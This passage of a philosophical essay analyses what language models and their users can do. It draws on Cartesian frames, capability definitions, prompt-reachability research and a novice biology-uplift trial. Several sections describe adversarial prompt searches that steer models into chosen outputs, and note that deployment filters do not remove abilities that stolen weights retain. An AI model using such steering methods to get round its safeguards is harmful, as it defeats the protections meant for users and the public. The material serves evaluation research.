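Making the agent slightly unsure of its own actions avoids the division by zero but can still give absurd answers. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always goes left because it believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case much else would go wrong too. A better method is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random, so that it learns what happens. But an action can have different effects when it is a rare accident. For example, an employer who can read a security guard's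 intentions may still hire him if he steals once on a random impulse, but not if he steals as a policy.

Testers of language models can make a similar mistake. The adding model sometimes writes out its steps without being asked. A tester could use the share of those replies that are right to predict the model's accuracy if it always wrote out its steps. If the model mostly writes out steps on easy sums, the prediction will be too high.

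From the outside, we can easily see that the agent in the puzzle could have had $10. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because we describe the problem first and then try different agents in it. They think we have already done most of the work by dividing the world into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent". Someone who evaluates a trained network has the same outside view and need not worry about spurious proofs. But many different policies fit the hole, and the hole does not determine which of them count as things this network could do.

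Salamon's question about "would" also remains open. Functional decision theory needs an account of logically impossible suppositions, and Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that even the theory's developers admit they lack a satisfactory one.

### Cartesian frames

After *Embedded Agency*, Garrabrant developed a way to describe the division between agent and world without treating any one division as correct. Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, calls each division a "frame". A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds has three parts:

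- a set A, the agent, whose members are the ways the agent can choose to be;
- a set E, the environment, whose members are the ways everything else can be;
- an evaluation function, written as a dot, that gives a world *a* · *e* in W for each *a* in A and *e* in E.

One can write a small Cartesian frame as a table, with a row for each member of A, a column for each member of E and a world in each cell. Kenny's card picker gives one such frame, with her choices as the rows and the possible orders of the cards as the columns.

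The slide set *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) defines what the agent of a frame C can bring about. Let S be a set of worlds, such as all the worlds where a given sentence is true.

- S is ensurable if some *a* in A gives a world in S for every *e* in E.
- S is preventable if some *a* in A gives a world outside S for every *e* in E.
- S is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.

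In a table, S is ensurable if one row lies entirely inside S, and preventable if one row lies entirely outside it. If S is ensurable, so is every set that contains S, because the same row lies inside that set too. Garrabrant calls this closure under supersets.

Ensurability and the guarantee in Coalition Logic are the same notion in different notation. Suppose a matrix represents one round of a game, with the coalition's joint actions as rows, everyone else's as columns, and the next states as cells. Then ⟨A⟩φ is true exactly when the set of states where φ is true is ensurable. Closure under supersets corresponds to monotonicity. Liveness corresponds to the fact that no row fits inside the empty set if there is at least one column.

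The slides illustrate control with an umbrella. The agent either carries one or doesn't, and the environment makes it rain or shine. The agent controls whether it has an umbrella, but it cannot ensure that it has one exactly when it rains. If it can see the weather first, it gets two more rows, "carry it only in rain" and "carry it only in sun", and it then also controls whether it has an umbrella exactly when it rains.

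Garrabrant then adds a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row now contains the meteor world, so every ensurable set contains it and no preventable set does. The agent no longer controls anything, although it can still ensure that either it has an umbrella or there is a meteor.

### The adding model in two frames

Cartesian frames have no probabilities, and Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, leave for future work the question of how to add them. We can still apply the definitions to the adding model by treating each "world" as the share of right answers in a long run of sums, so that W contains 0%, 20% and 95%. The model is reliable if the share is at least 90%, which is true only in the 95% world.

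| | Plain question | Request for written steps | Instruction to answer wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained policy | 20% | 95% | 0% |

If other people choose the prompt, the columns belong to the environment and the agent has a single row. That row contains all three worlds, so the only set the agent can ensure is W, and it cannot ensure that it is reliable.

If the choice of prompt counts as the agent's, the table has three rows and one column, although the weights and scores are unchanged. The row for written steps contains only the 95% world, so the agent can ensure reliability. It can also prevent reliability by choosing either of the other prompts, and therefore controls it.

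Garrabrant and his co-authors call this move internalizing when a choice goes from the environment to the agent, and externalizing when it goes the other way. They compare the smaller agent to one member of a team, since the larger agent's behaviour depends on both what the smaller one does and that choice. Here the team is the trained policy and whoever picks the prompt.

*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) gives a rule that covers such cases if each prompt is treated as a separate game. If the agent chooses which game to play, it can ensure whatever it could ensure in at least one of them, apart from some degenerate cases. If the environment chooses, the agent can ensure only what it could ensure in all of them. Garrabrant at first also claimed that an agent choosing between games controls only what it controls in one of them, but withdrew this after Ramana Kumar,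 a commenter, found a counterexample. The adding model is also a counterexample, because the agent has only one option when the prompt is fixed, and so controls nothing, but controls whether it is reliable once it can choose among the prompts.

The boundary between agent and environment can also be drawn at an intermediate point. Suppose a developer's software either adds a request for written steps to the user's message or passes the message unchanged. Suppose also that the request has no effect if the user has told the model to answer wrongly. The agent is now the model plus this software, and the user is the environment.

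| | User asks plainly | User says to answer wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Software adds the request | 95% | 0% |
| Software adds nothing | 20% | 0% |

This agent can prevent reliability by adding nothing, but it cannot ensure reliability because of the second column. Garrabrant and his co-authors define an operation called assuming, which removes columns. If we assume that the user asks plainly, the agent controls whether it is reliable. A developer who says that her product can add is probably making a similar assumption.

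### What the frames leave open

Garrabrant presents the freedom to redraw the boundary as a strength. One of his aims is to make notions such as "input" and "output" depend less on exactly where the boundary lies. But whether the adding model can add depends entirely on where the boundary lies, as the frames show. Two people who disagree about whether it can add may agree about every test result and differ only about who chooses the prompt.

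But the definitions give no reason to prefer one frame to another, and they don't restrict the rows. Adding a row in which the model answers every sum correctly would bring back the triviality result. Garrabrant openly says that the theory's most basic assumption is that "an agent can freely choose from a set of available actions".

The framework also treats agent and environment symmetrically. Swapping the rows and columns of the umbrella table gives a frame in which the weather is the agent and can ensure rain. Anything therefore has options in this sense once someone writes down a table that gives it more than one row, even if it doesn't deliberate or have a mind.

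### Schwarz on the power to will

In *The Mystery of Agency*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the assumption of free choice seems natural. He argues that we ordinarily credit agents with a special power to "will" things, one that nothing in nature constrains and that they cannot be mistaken about.

One argument for this conclusion starts with Frank Jackson's example of a doctor, Jill. Drug A would relieve her patient's minor skin condition. Of drugs B and C, one would cure it and the other would kill the patient, and Jill doesn't know which is which. Given what she knows, she ought to give drug A. But suppose someone has secretly replaced the contents of drug A's packet. Jill then can't give drug A, so it is more accurate to say that she ought to give the drug in that packet.

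Even that may be impossible, because she might be about to have a seizure. If what she ought to do depends only on her information, and she must be able to do it, then her information has to guarantee that she can. Schwarz concludes that only a special act of trying or willing would qualify.

Another way to explain where options come from starts with how we treat the causes of a choice. Jack can take a bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were very rich, but nobody advises him to hire it because that would mean he was rich. When we evaluate a choice, we consider what would follow from it and ignore what would have led to it, as if the choice had no causes.

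Schwarz thinks the resulting picture "looks crazy" but is almost correct, and defends it by describing how he would design a robot. If "raise the left arm" were one of the robot's options, the design would fail whenever the robot stood too close to a wall. A better design gives the robot a set of basic motor commands, one of which sends a signal that normally raises the arm. The robot's database records what tends to follow each command in various circumstances.

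This robot gains little from doubting whether a command is available, because if its power is off, it has no decision to make. Its database also shouldn't contain beliefs about what would have caused a command, because the robot might then pick a command in order to have had a better past. So the robot will treat its commands as always available and as having no causes. Both beliefs are false, since its processor and its data determine what it does, but a robot that holds them will make sensible decisions. Schwarz doubts that any replacement for this picture would be both accurate and practical.

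His defence explains why a deliberating agent treats its basic actions as free, much as Yudkowsky's does, but it doesn't explain which larger things the agent can do with them. Schwarz thinks the robot has to learn this from experience, mainly by trial and error. If it has lifted both lighter and heavier weights, it can be confident of lifting 18 kilograms, because its abilities have had no strange gaps so far. This inference is riskier for a language model, as GPT-4.1's uneven results on matched pairs of problems suggest.

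### Networks that do not deliberate

A language model's list of token scores resembles Salamon's list of alternatives, but if the model was trained only to predict text, the scores estimate how likely each token is to come next, not how good the outcome would be. Some game-playing networks fit her definition better because they estimate the future reward for each legal move and the software picks the move with the highest estimate, but someone still has to supply the list of moves.

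A network could also weigh alternatives internally without listing them in its output. Since an observer can describe almost anything as weighing alternatives, this claim needs evidence from inside the network. Evidence that the network represents several possible replies and predicts what would follow from each, and that changing one of those predictions changes which reply it gives, would support the claim.

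A learned policy may not need to consider alternatives. Salamon notes that a designer with unlimited computing power could work out the best policy in advance and build it in, so that the agent would never have to consider any. Training might do something similar for common tasks. The resulting network could be very good at addition and have no options in Yudkowsky's sense.

Models that write out their reasoning sometimes list possible approaches and then choose one. If the choice really depends on the list, the listed approaches are options in the planner's sense. The list may still be wrong about what the model can do. The adding model might leave out working in written steps, which would help it, and include looking up the answer with a tool it doesn't have.

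Tokens are also somewhat like Schwarz's motor commands, since the whole vocabulary is usually available at every step. He adds a requirement that seems to avoid the trivial conclusion that a model can do anything it could write down. Jill can give drug B, which is the cure, but "cure the patient" does not properly describe any of her options, because she does not know which drug is the cure. Similarly, the adding model can write "57" when asked for 23 + 34, but perhaps "give the right answer" does not describe any of its options.

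Schwarz's test is whether the agent could rationally doubt which choice is right. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. That leaves no room for doubt about the sum of 23 and 34, so the test fails to exclude "give the right answer". Know-how failed to exclude it for the same reason, because the question already contains all the information needed.

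The tester's own options are easier to identify. She considers several prompts, predicts what the model would do with each, and picks one. Asking the model for written steps is an option in her deliberation, whether or not the network deliberates.

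## What a model can do and what a person can do with it

Testers who try several prompts and report the best score rely on a definition of capability that they seldom write down. Harding and Sharadin reconstruct this definition in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On their account, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it does the task reliably across the whole range of questions that make it up. These conditions do not include the weights, because Harding and Sharadin count a network with different weights as a different model.

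Like Brown's definition, this one requires some choice that leads to success in every case. Here the choice is of conditions and the cases are the questions, though "reliably" weakens "every" to a high success rate. But when Kenny's card picker can pick a card that is red or black, she chooses the card herself. In this definition, the tester chooses the conditions, and the model is credited with the ability. In Garrabrant's terms, the definition internalizes the tester's choice.

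Harding and Sharadin themselves think the definition is too broad, and they amend it by requiring, roughly, that the model would succeed if it tried. Part of the problem concerns who is supposed to have the ability and which prompts count, and these questions arise before the question of trying.

### The model, the user and the pair

Let *m* be the model, *u* the user who writes the prompts, and π the policy that the model's weights determine. Let γ be the outcome that the task gets done, with probability at least 0.9. Three different claims are easy to confuse:

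| Claim | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The model can | ⟨⟨m⟩⟩γ | γ comes about whatever the user types |
| The user can, using the model | ⟨⟨u⟩⟩γ, with *m* committed to π | The user has a way of prompting this model that brings about γ |
| The two together can | ⟨⟨m, u⟩⟩γ | The model and the user have a joint strategy that brings about γ |

The adding model can ensure right answers together with a user but not by itself, since the user may tell it to answer wrongly.

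The claim about the user depends on committing the model to π. In standard ATL, ⟨⟨u⟩⟩γ is true only if the user has a strategy that achieves γ whatever the model replies, even nonsense, which means she could achieve it without the model's help. Once the model is committed, the same formula describes what she can do with this network.

If the model's strategy set contains only π, then the user can bring about γ using the model exactly when the two together can. The model's half of any joint strategy has to be π, so only the user's half is left to choose. The practitioners' definition requires only that a good prompt exist, which is objective ability for the pair. The user may still lack know-how, which requires one way of prompting that works in every situation she cannot tell apart from her own.

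Suppose a user doesn't know whether she is talking to the adding model or to a different network that does worse when it writes out steps. No single prompt is sure to work, but she can try both prompts on a few sums whose totals she knows and keep the better one, just as the doctor orders a blood test before choosing a treatment. This works for addition because she can recognise a right answer. Someone who asks for help because she doesn't know the subject may be unable to run the test.

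Claims about what people can do with a model matter a great deal for safety. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model even if the model cannot create malware. They leave analyzing such claims to other work.

### One prompt for every question, or one for each

"Some prompt works" can mean two things:

- There is a prompt such that, for every question, the model answers correctly.
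- For every question, there is a prompt such that the model answers correctly.

Only the order of the quantifiers differs, as it did when we read the card picker's table by rows and then by columns. But allowing a separate prompt for each question makes success far too easy. The prompt for 23 + 34 can be "The answer is 57. What is 23 + 34?", and with prompts like this, any model that can copy will pass any test. In a similar example from Harding and Sharadin, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever she asks, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gets the sum right only by coincidence, because it is following an instruction that has nothing to do with adding.

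The practitioners' definition requires one set of conditions for all the questions, which seems to avoid this, but Harding and Sharadin define a prompting strategy as any function from questions to inputs. Most real strategies are templates, with fixed text and a gap for the question, but the definition also allows a function that works out each total and writes it into the prompt. That single strategy succeeds on every sum. If every function counts, then "one strategy for all questions" is true whenever "one prompt for each question" is. The order of the quantifiers matters only if we restrict the functions, for instance to templates. Even a template can contain an answer key if the list of questions is finite and the prompt is long enough.

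In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that for several common designs, including GPT-style transformers, almost every setting of the weights gives a network in which every output has an input that produces it. This makes it even clearer how weak the condition "for each output, some input" is. The inputs in the proof are lists of real-valued vectors, and ordinary text supplies only some of these. They also stress that finding the right input may take an infeasible amount of computation or information.

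### Prompts as programs

Even the demanding order, with one prompt for all questions, can be easy to satisfy if prompts may be as long as we like. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that prompting is Turing complete. This means that prompts can make a single network compute anything that any computer program can compute. (A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models.) In full, the theorem is:

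There is a single transformer that can compute any computable function *f* when given the right prompt for *f*. When it receives that prompt followed by any input *x*, it outputs *f*(*x*).

The proof builds the transformer by hand:

1. Take a program for *f*, written for a simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. Its instructions are to move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction if the current digit is 0 (or if it is 1), or stop.
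2. Write this program out as the prompt. The whole construction needs only 23 different tokens.
3. The transformer carries out one instruction at a time and adds a record of each step to the text. From this record it can work out what is on the tapes and which instruction comes next.
4. When it reaches the instruction to stop, it writes down the result.

The prompt comes before the input and does not depend on it, so it cannot state the answer. It also cannot list every answer, because it is finite and there may be infinitely many inputs. The transformer can't have memorised the functions, because there are infinitely many of those too. The written steps are necessary, and Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that transformers without them cannot even compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. They assume that the network's arithmetic is exact, and the steps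 may take up as much text as the program needs.

The theorem shows that some setting of the weights would make such a transformer, not that any existing chatbot is one. More importantly for ability claims, all the skill specific to *f* is in the prompt. In the same sense, a laptop can play chess at grandmaster level once somebody installs a program that does. If a person has to write a complete program for a task before the model can do it, she already knows how to do the task.

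Separate work, with a different construction, reaches a similar result for networks that people use. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, use a Lag system, which repeatedly reads the first two symbols of a string, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a rule, and moves forward by one symbol. Their list of 1,857 rules is enough to run any program. An automated search then found a single prompt under which one of Meta's Llama 4 models applied every rule correctly. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, had already found such a prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a list of 2,027 rules.

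Lewandowski and his co-authors then repeated the exercise with networks whose weights were random. For each network, they trained only a separate encoder and decoder, which translated the symbols into and out of a form that suited the network. Above a certain size, these networks also applied all 1,857 rules. The researchers conclude that training improves a network's "programmability", meaning how easily someone can find a suitable prompt, but does not give the network its computational power.

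I put less weight on the computational power than they do. In each case the network only has to look up 1,857 rules, so a printed table could replace it, and the loop around it does the rest of the computation. For the random networks, the trained encoder and decoder also do part of the computation. We learn as little from an ability that a trained model shares with a random one as we did from the abilities we got by letting Σ contain every possible policy. Programmability is the more useful idea, because it depends on both the weights and the person looking for the prompt.

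### Which outputs a prompt can reach

Control theory studies how to steer a system by choosing its inputs. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies it to prompting. It treats the existing text as the state of the system and the tokens a user adds as the control input. An output is reachable from a given text if some control input makes the model produce it. The paper excludes the trivial case in which the user types the output herself.

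The experiments used three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. For each passage of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, a search program looked for up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make a chosen target token the most likely continuation. The search succeeded more than 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in Wikipedia, and at least 85% of the time when the target was among the 75 tokens that were already most likely. When targets were drawn from the whole vocabulary, it succeeded about 46% of the time with Falcon-7b. In some cases, four tokens or fewer were enough to turn one of the least likely continuations into the most likely.

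The search was given the passage and the target, and it chose a separate prompt for each case. The results therefore show how easily someone who already has the answer can make a model repeat it, but they provide little evidence about whether a model can find the answer. They are the relevant kind of evidence for judging a claim that a model will never write something, though, and they give reason to doubt such claims.

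Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit for a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. Both the fixed passage and the added tokens contribute to the layer's output. If the passage's contribution deviates too far from the target, no *k* added tokens can correct it, and the amount they can correct grows in proportion to *k*. *When control meets large language models* (2026) explains that successful searches give a lower bound on what prompts can reach and the theorem gives an upper bound. The gap between these bounds is wide because the theorem covers one layer and a language model has many.

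*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies whole conversations. The reachable set contains the outputs that some sequence of user messages can produce from one given opening. The controllable set contains the outputs reachable from every opening or, in a relaxed version, from at least a chosen share of openings. Nobody can derive these sets from the weights of a large network, so *GenCtrl* estimates them by sampling.

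To analyze the sampling, we divide the possible outputs into *b* ranges. If random user messages produce a given range with probability at least *p*, the chance of never seeing it in *n* tries is at most (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The chance of missing at least one such range is at most *b*(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With ten ranges and *p* = 0.05, 104 tries bring this chance below 5%. The argument uses no facts about the network, so it works for any model.

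In one experiment, a simulated user asked for a story with a certain level of formality, on a scale from 0 to 1. After each attempt, the user reported the measured formality and asked again. When the opening request contained no examples, none of three small models could cover the whole scale within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it from at least 90% of opening requests, but SmolLM3-3B still did not.

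A model can cover the whole scale and still miss the level a user requests. With no examples in the prompt, even a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for levels chosen at random. Asking for some other number might therefore produce a story of formality 0.3. In that case, the user and the model together have the ability to produce it, but an ordinary user lacks that ability because she doesn't know which number to ask for.

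Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, take up this method and treat whoever writes the prompts, whether a person or another AI system, as the controller. They suggest that regulators could use such results as certificates of what a model can and cannot be made to do, and they write that these certificates do not depend on any particular distribution of prompts. That claim is too strong, because Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees apply only to the distribution of inputs the tester has chosen. In the example with 104 tries, random sampling will probably miss an output that one message in a thousand would produce, but an attacker who deliberately searches for that message may find it.

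### What 20 tokens can contain

A tester can keep answers out of prompts by keeping the prompts short. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the tester puts the same 20-token prompt before every question. There are 50,000²⁰, or about 2³¹², such prompts. If the model always takes the most likely token, each prompt produces exactly one set of answers. A test with 1,000 four-option questions has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible answer keys, so the prompts can produce at most about 2³¹² of them. To cover every answer key, the prompts would have to be at least 129 tokens long.

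If someone chooses the answer key at random after training, the weights contain no information about it. The chance that some 20-token prompt gives a perfect score is then at most 2³¹²/2²⁰⁰⁰, or 2⁻¹⁶⁸⁸. A similar calculation shows that the chance that one scores even 60% is below 2⁻⁸⁰. So if a model scores 90% on a real test with a 20-token prompt, the prompt can't simply be a coded answer key.

Searching over prompts can still inflate scores. If a model guesses at random and each prompt leads to fresh guesses, the best of 10,000 prompts will typically score about 30% on this test instead of 25%. Testers can avoid this by using one set of questions to choose the prompt and another to score it.

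The bound also depends on using the same prompt throughout. A separate 20-token prompt for each question can carry up to 312 bits, when two would be enough to give away the answer. A helpful user can also leak information in subtler ways, for example by replying "Are you sure?" only when the answer is wrong.

A more serious limitation is that counting bits can rule out a prompt that lists unrelated answers, but not one that gives a short method for finding the answers. For the 8,100 two-digit sums, an arbitrary table of answers drawn from the 179 possible totals would take about 60,600 bits, or nearly 3,900 tokens. But "add the units, carry any ten, then add the tens" takes only a dozen or so tokens and determines every entry in the real table.

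If a model adds correctly only after receiving that sentence, it could already follow instructions about digits, but it may not have had a method for adding. Qiu and colleagues' transformer is the extreme case, since it can only follow instructions. The request for written steps, by contrast, doesn't mention units or carrying, so the adding model's method must come from its weights. To decide how much of an ability belongs to the model, a tester therefore has to consider the prompt's content as well as its length.

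### Novices with language models in a laboratory

Search programs can try thousands of prompts and check each result, whereas people usually try a few, and beginners may not recognize a good answer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of what beginners could do, with 153 participants who had little or no laboratory experience.

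The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours. One group of 76 people could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that screen for dangerous biology turned off. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. Participants then worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

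The main outcome was finishing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people with language models finished all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The largest difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, but this was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059).

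In Coalition Logic, a coalition keeps all its abilities when a new member joins. But real people may follow bad advice, so access to a model could in principle make them worse at a task. A difference of one person is not evidence that this happened here.

The trial is also only weak evidence that the models didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis added afterwards, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than no benefit.

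The same generation of models had outperformed experts on written biology tests. The users seem to account for part of the gap. About 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to a model, although much of the work involved judging things by eye. People who used the models more were not noticeably more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may fail to notice wrong answers or not know what to ask next. If so, they would lack the test that lets a user of the adding model find a good prompt.

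The models' answers were also part of the problem. When participants asked for help assembling DNA, the models frequently suggested the wrong sequences and materials. The trial can't show which of these mistakes a better prompt would have avoided. To find out, researchers could give some novices expert-written prompts and compare them with novices who write their own.

The success rates are averages over beginners using models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating them as worst-case estimates. The claim that a user and a model together can complete the procedure is true if just one user finds the right prompts. Nine participants finished the core tasks, five of them without any language model. It would have been true that those five could finish the tasks using a model, but this would have given no information about the model.

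## Whether a model would succeed if it tried

Harding and Sharadin also require that a model would succeed if it tried. This requirement adapts an old account of human ability, the conditional analysis, on which a person can do A if and only if she would do A if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Hume. Part of its appeal is that, like Yudkowsky's account of "could", it lets someone have an ability even if everything she does is determined in advance.

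A network with fixed weights has only one strategy, so the analysis looks promising for it too. The network's abilities would depend on what happens when it tries, which may differ from what it usually does.

The analysis also draws a distinction that the possibility view misses. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan 2016) describes Susie, a small child who rarely even hits the dartboard. She might hit the bull with her next throw, and she might say the opening sentence of Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*. Both are possible and both would be surprising, but only saying the sentence is clearly within her power, because she would say it if she tried.

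### Red candy, a missed putt and a wrapped glass

The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red candy. If the man chose to take a piece, he would take it, since nothing is wrong with his hand. But he cannot bring himself to choose it, so it seems wrong to say that he can take one, even though the conditional is true.

Conversely, a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses presumably had the ability to sink it, even though it is false that she would have sunk it if she had tried. One could reply that she lacked the specific ability to sink that putt but kept the general ability to sink putts like it. This may defend the analysis against the golfer case, but not against the candy case.

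Similar problems arise for things that never try to do anything. A glass is fragile if it is disposed to break when struck. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile but would not break if struck, and philosophers call the packing a mask. A glass that would turn to steel just before anything struck it is also fragile but would not break, and they call whatever causes the change a fink.

Some philosophers conclude that simple conditionals are at fault, and that an ability is a disposition to succeed when one tries. Randolph Clarke objects that if something outside a person's control would stop them from acting, they are in one ordinary sense unable to act, whatever their dispositions.

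Both descriptions are useful for language models. If a filter blocks every harmful reply before users see it, Harding and Sharadin say that the model keeps its general ability to write such replies but lacks the ability as deployed. Software that passed dangerous requests to a weaker model would work more like a fink. In either case, a company could truthfully say that its product cannot produce harmful replies, although anyone who stole the model's weights could get them.

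### An available action that would work

Mandelkern and his co-authors keep the conditional but change what the person tries. On their act conditional analysis, S can do A if and only if there is some action B, possibly different from A, that is practically available to S and such that S would do A if she tried to do B. A golfer whose ball was blown off course by a freak gust could have made the shot if aiming to the right of a certain tree would have worked. Someone who would breathe abnormally if he tried to breathe normally can still breathe normally by trying to work on a paper. The man with the phobia cannot take the candy, because taking it is not practically available to him.

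Roughly, an action is practically available if the agent could reasonably settle on it as a way of reaching the goal, which requires knowing that it is one. Mandelkern and colleagues give the example of Lizzie, who faces a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize. She can press the seventh button, which happens to be the winning one, but she doesn't know this, so it would be misleading for her to say that she can win. A bystander who knows the answer may still say, "She can win, she just has to press the seventh." Mandelkern and colleagues call the first reading subjective and the second objective. This distinction closely matches the one between know-how and objective ability in the logics with imperfect information.

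The analysis also resembles Brown's, since both require some option that leads to success. But Brown considers every outcome of the option, while the act conditional analysis considers only the closest world in which the agent tries it. Kenny's disputed principle therefore holds again. If trying something would lead the card picker to a red or black card, then she gets a red card or a black one in the closest world where she tries it, so she can pick red or she can pick black. One reply is that "she can pick red or she can pick black" is true even though neither half is definitely true. Another is that the principle fails for general abilities, because she may be able to pick one or other colour in most normal situations without being able to pick red in most of them or black in most of them.

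The main gap is that the analysis does not explain practical availability. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that it does not say why taking a candy is available to most people but not to Lehrer's man. Mandelkern and his co-authors accept that facts about abilities may influence which actions are reasonable, and say they aim to elucidate ability claims without reducing them to something else. As with a repertoire in ATL, someone has to supply the set of available actions before the analysis can determine whether an ability claim is true.

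Whether someone counts as able to do something also depends on the conversation. A man who says "I'm not able to come to dinner, I'm going to a movie" may be telling the truth, because he has ruled dinner out. His friend can reply, also truthfully, that he is able to come, since he could skip the movie. A chatbot's "I can't help with that" is similar, and is poor evidence about what its weights can produce.

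The authors also discuss subjects that cannot try, such as an elevator that is able to carry three thousand pounds. They suggest this means, roughly, that enough normal people have an available action that would make the elevator carry the load. On this reading, "a language model can add" would mean that ordinary users can get it to add. Nobody would then have to decide whether a model tries to do anything, but what the model can do would depend on whether its users know to ask for written steps.

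### Success across many situations

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, avoids the problem of the missed putt by replacing the single closest world with a success rate. On her account, an agent can do A if and only if she succeeds often enough across the relevant situations where she intends to do A, so one miss hardly affects the golfer's ability.

Jaster's account also allows for degrees of ability. A more reliable archer hits the target in more of the situations in which she intends to. Jaster also weights each performance by its quality, so playing a piano piece flawlessly counts for more than stumbling through it. She defines ability in terms of intending rather than trying because trying may itself be an action. If it is, the ability to try would have to be explained in terms of trying to try, and so on without end.

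A patient in a coma would raise her arm if she intended to, since she would have to be awake to intend it. On Jaster's view she still lacks the ability. If we hold the coma fixed, she never intends to raise her arm, so her success rate is undefined or zero. An agent therefore has an ability only if she has the intention in at least one relevant situation.

Which situations are relevant depends on the context. Someone with a broken arm can do a handstand if we vary the state of his arm and hold his training and sense of balance fixed, but not if we hold the break fixed too. Jaster regards this flexibility as a strength, because ordinary ability claims vary in the same way. The flexibility is less helpful to a tester who wants to know which facts about a model to hold fixed. It is also difficult to decide when a language model intends anything.

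### A definition for models

Harding and Sharadin want an account of model capabilities to satisfy three requirements. The first is reliability. They imagine a model that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could produce any answer a good model gives, but it is able to do very little. The second is that a capability should survive changes in how testers elicit it. The third is that successes should not be coincidences. A man who correctly sorts Ming vases from forgeries may have memorised which is which, or may be picking out the damaged vases, which happen to be the forgeries.

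The practitioners' definition, on which some set of background conditions must make the model reliable, satisfies the first two requirements but not the third. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a conditional:

A model M can do a task if and only if there are background conditions under which, reliably across the task's questions, M succeeds if the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at the task.

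They call an output of this kind "trying", but nothing in the account depends on the word, and it does not require a will or a conscious effort. They propose a behavioural test with two parts. An output counts as an attempt at the task if

1. it changes when the tester changes something relevant to the task, and
2. it stays the same when the tester changes something irrelevant.

For addition, changing 23 to 24 is relevant, but rewording "What is 23 + 34?" as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" is not. The table shows the test's result for four ways of answering that question.

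| How the model replies | Changes when 23 becomes 24 | Survives rewording | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct total | yes | yes | yes |
| Says 57 because the prompt tells it to | no | yes | no |
| Picks a random number from 50 to 60 | usually | rarely | no |
| Gives the correct total plus one | yes | yes | yes |

An attempt does not have to succeed, so the last model is trying to add and failing.

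The full protocol has five steps:

1. Decide what counts as success at the task, and generate many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out the next two steps for each.
3. Put every question to the model and record the output.
4. Apply a test for trying that was settled in advance, and discard the outputs that fail it.
5. Conclude that the model can do the task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the outputs that remain. Otherwise, conclude that it cannot.

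The second half of step 5 is riskier than the first. The definition covers every set of background conditions, but a tester tries only a few, so a negative verdict may just mean that nobody tried the right prompt.

### The adding model under the protocol

When the prompt asks for written steps, the adding model is right 95% of the time. Its correct answers change with the numbers in the question and should mostly stay the same when the question is reworded, so they count as attempts. Success under one suitable set of conditions is enough to show ability, so the adding model can add, even though it scores poorly on questions that don't ask for steps.

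Telling the model to answer wrongly doesn't remove the ability either. If the model obeys by giving the correct total plus one, the test classifies its replies as failed attempts at addition, which seems wrong because the model appears to be succeeding at something else. A tester could check this by changing "wrongly" to "correctly" in the prompt and seeing whether the replies become right. If the model instead answers with random numbers, step 4 discards them. In both cases, the model still succeeds when asked for written steps.

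However, discarding outputs can inflate a score. Suppose the adding model gives the right total on each plain question with probability 0.2 and spreads the remaining 0.8 evenly over the 178 wrong totals. A tester rewords each question once and keeps the first reply only if the second matches it.

- The model is right both times with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.
- It gives the same wrong total both times with probability 178 × (0.8/178)², or about 0.0036.

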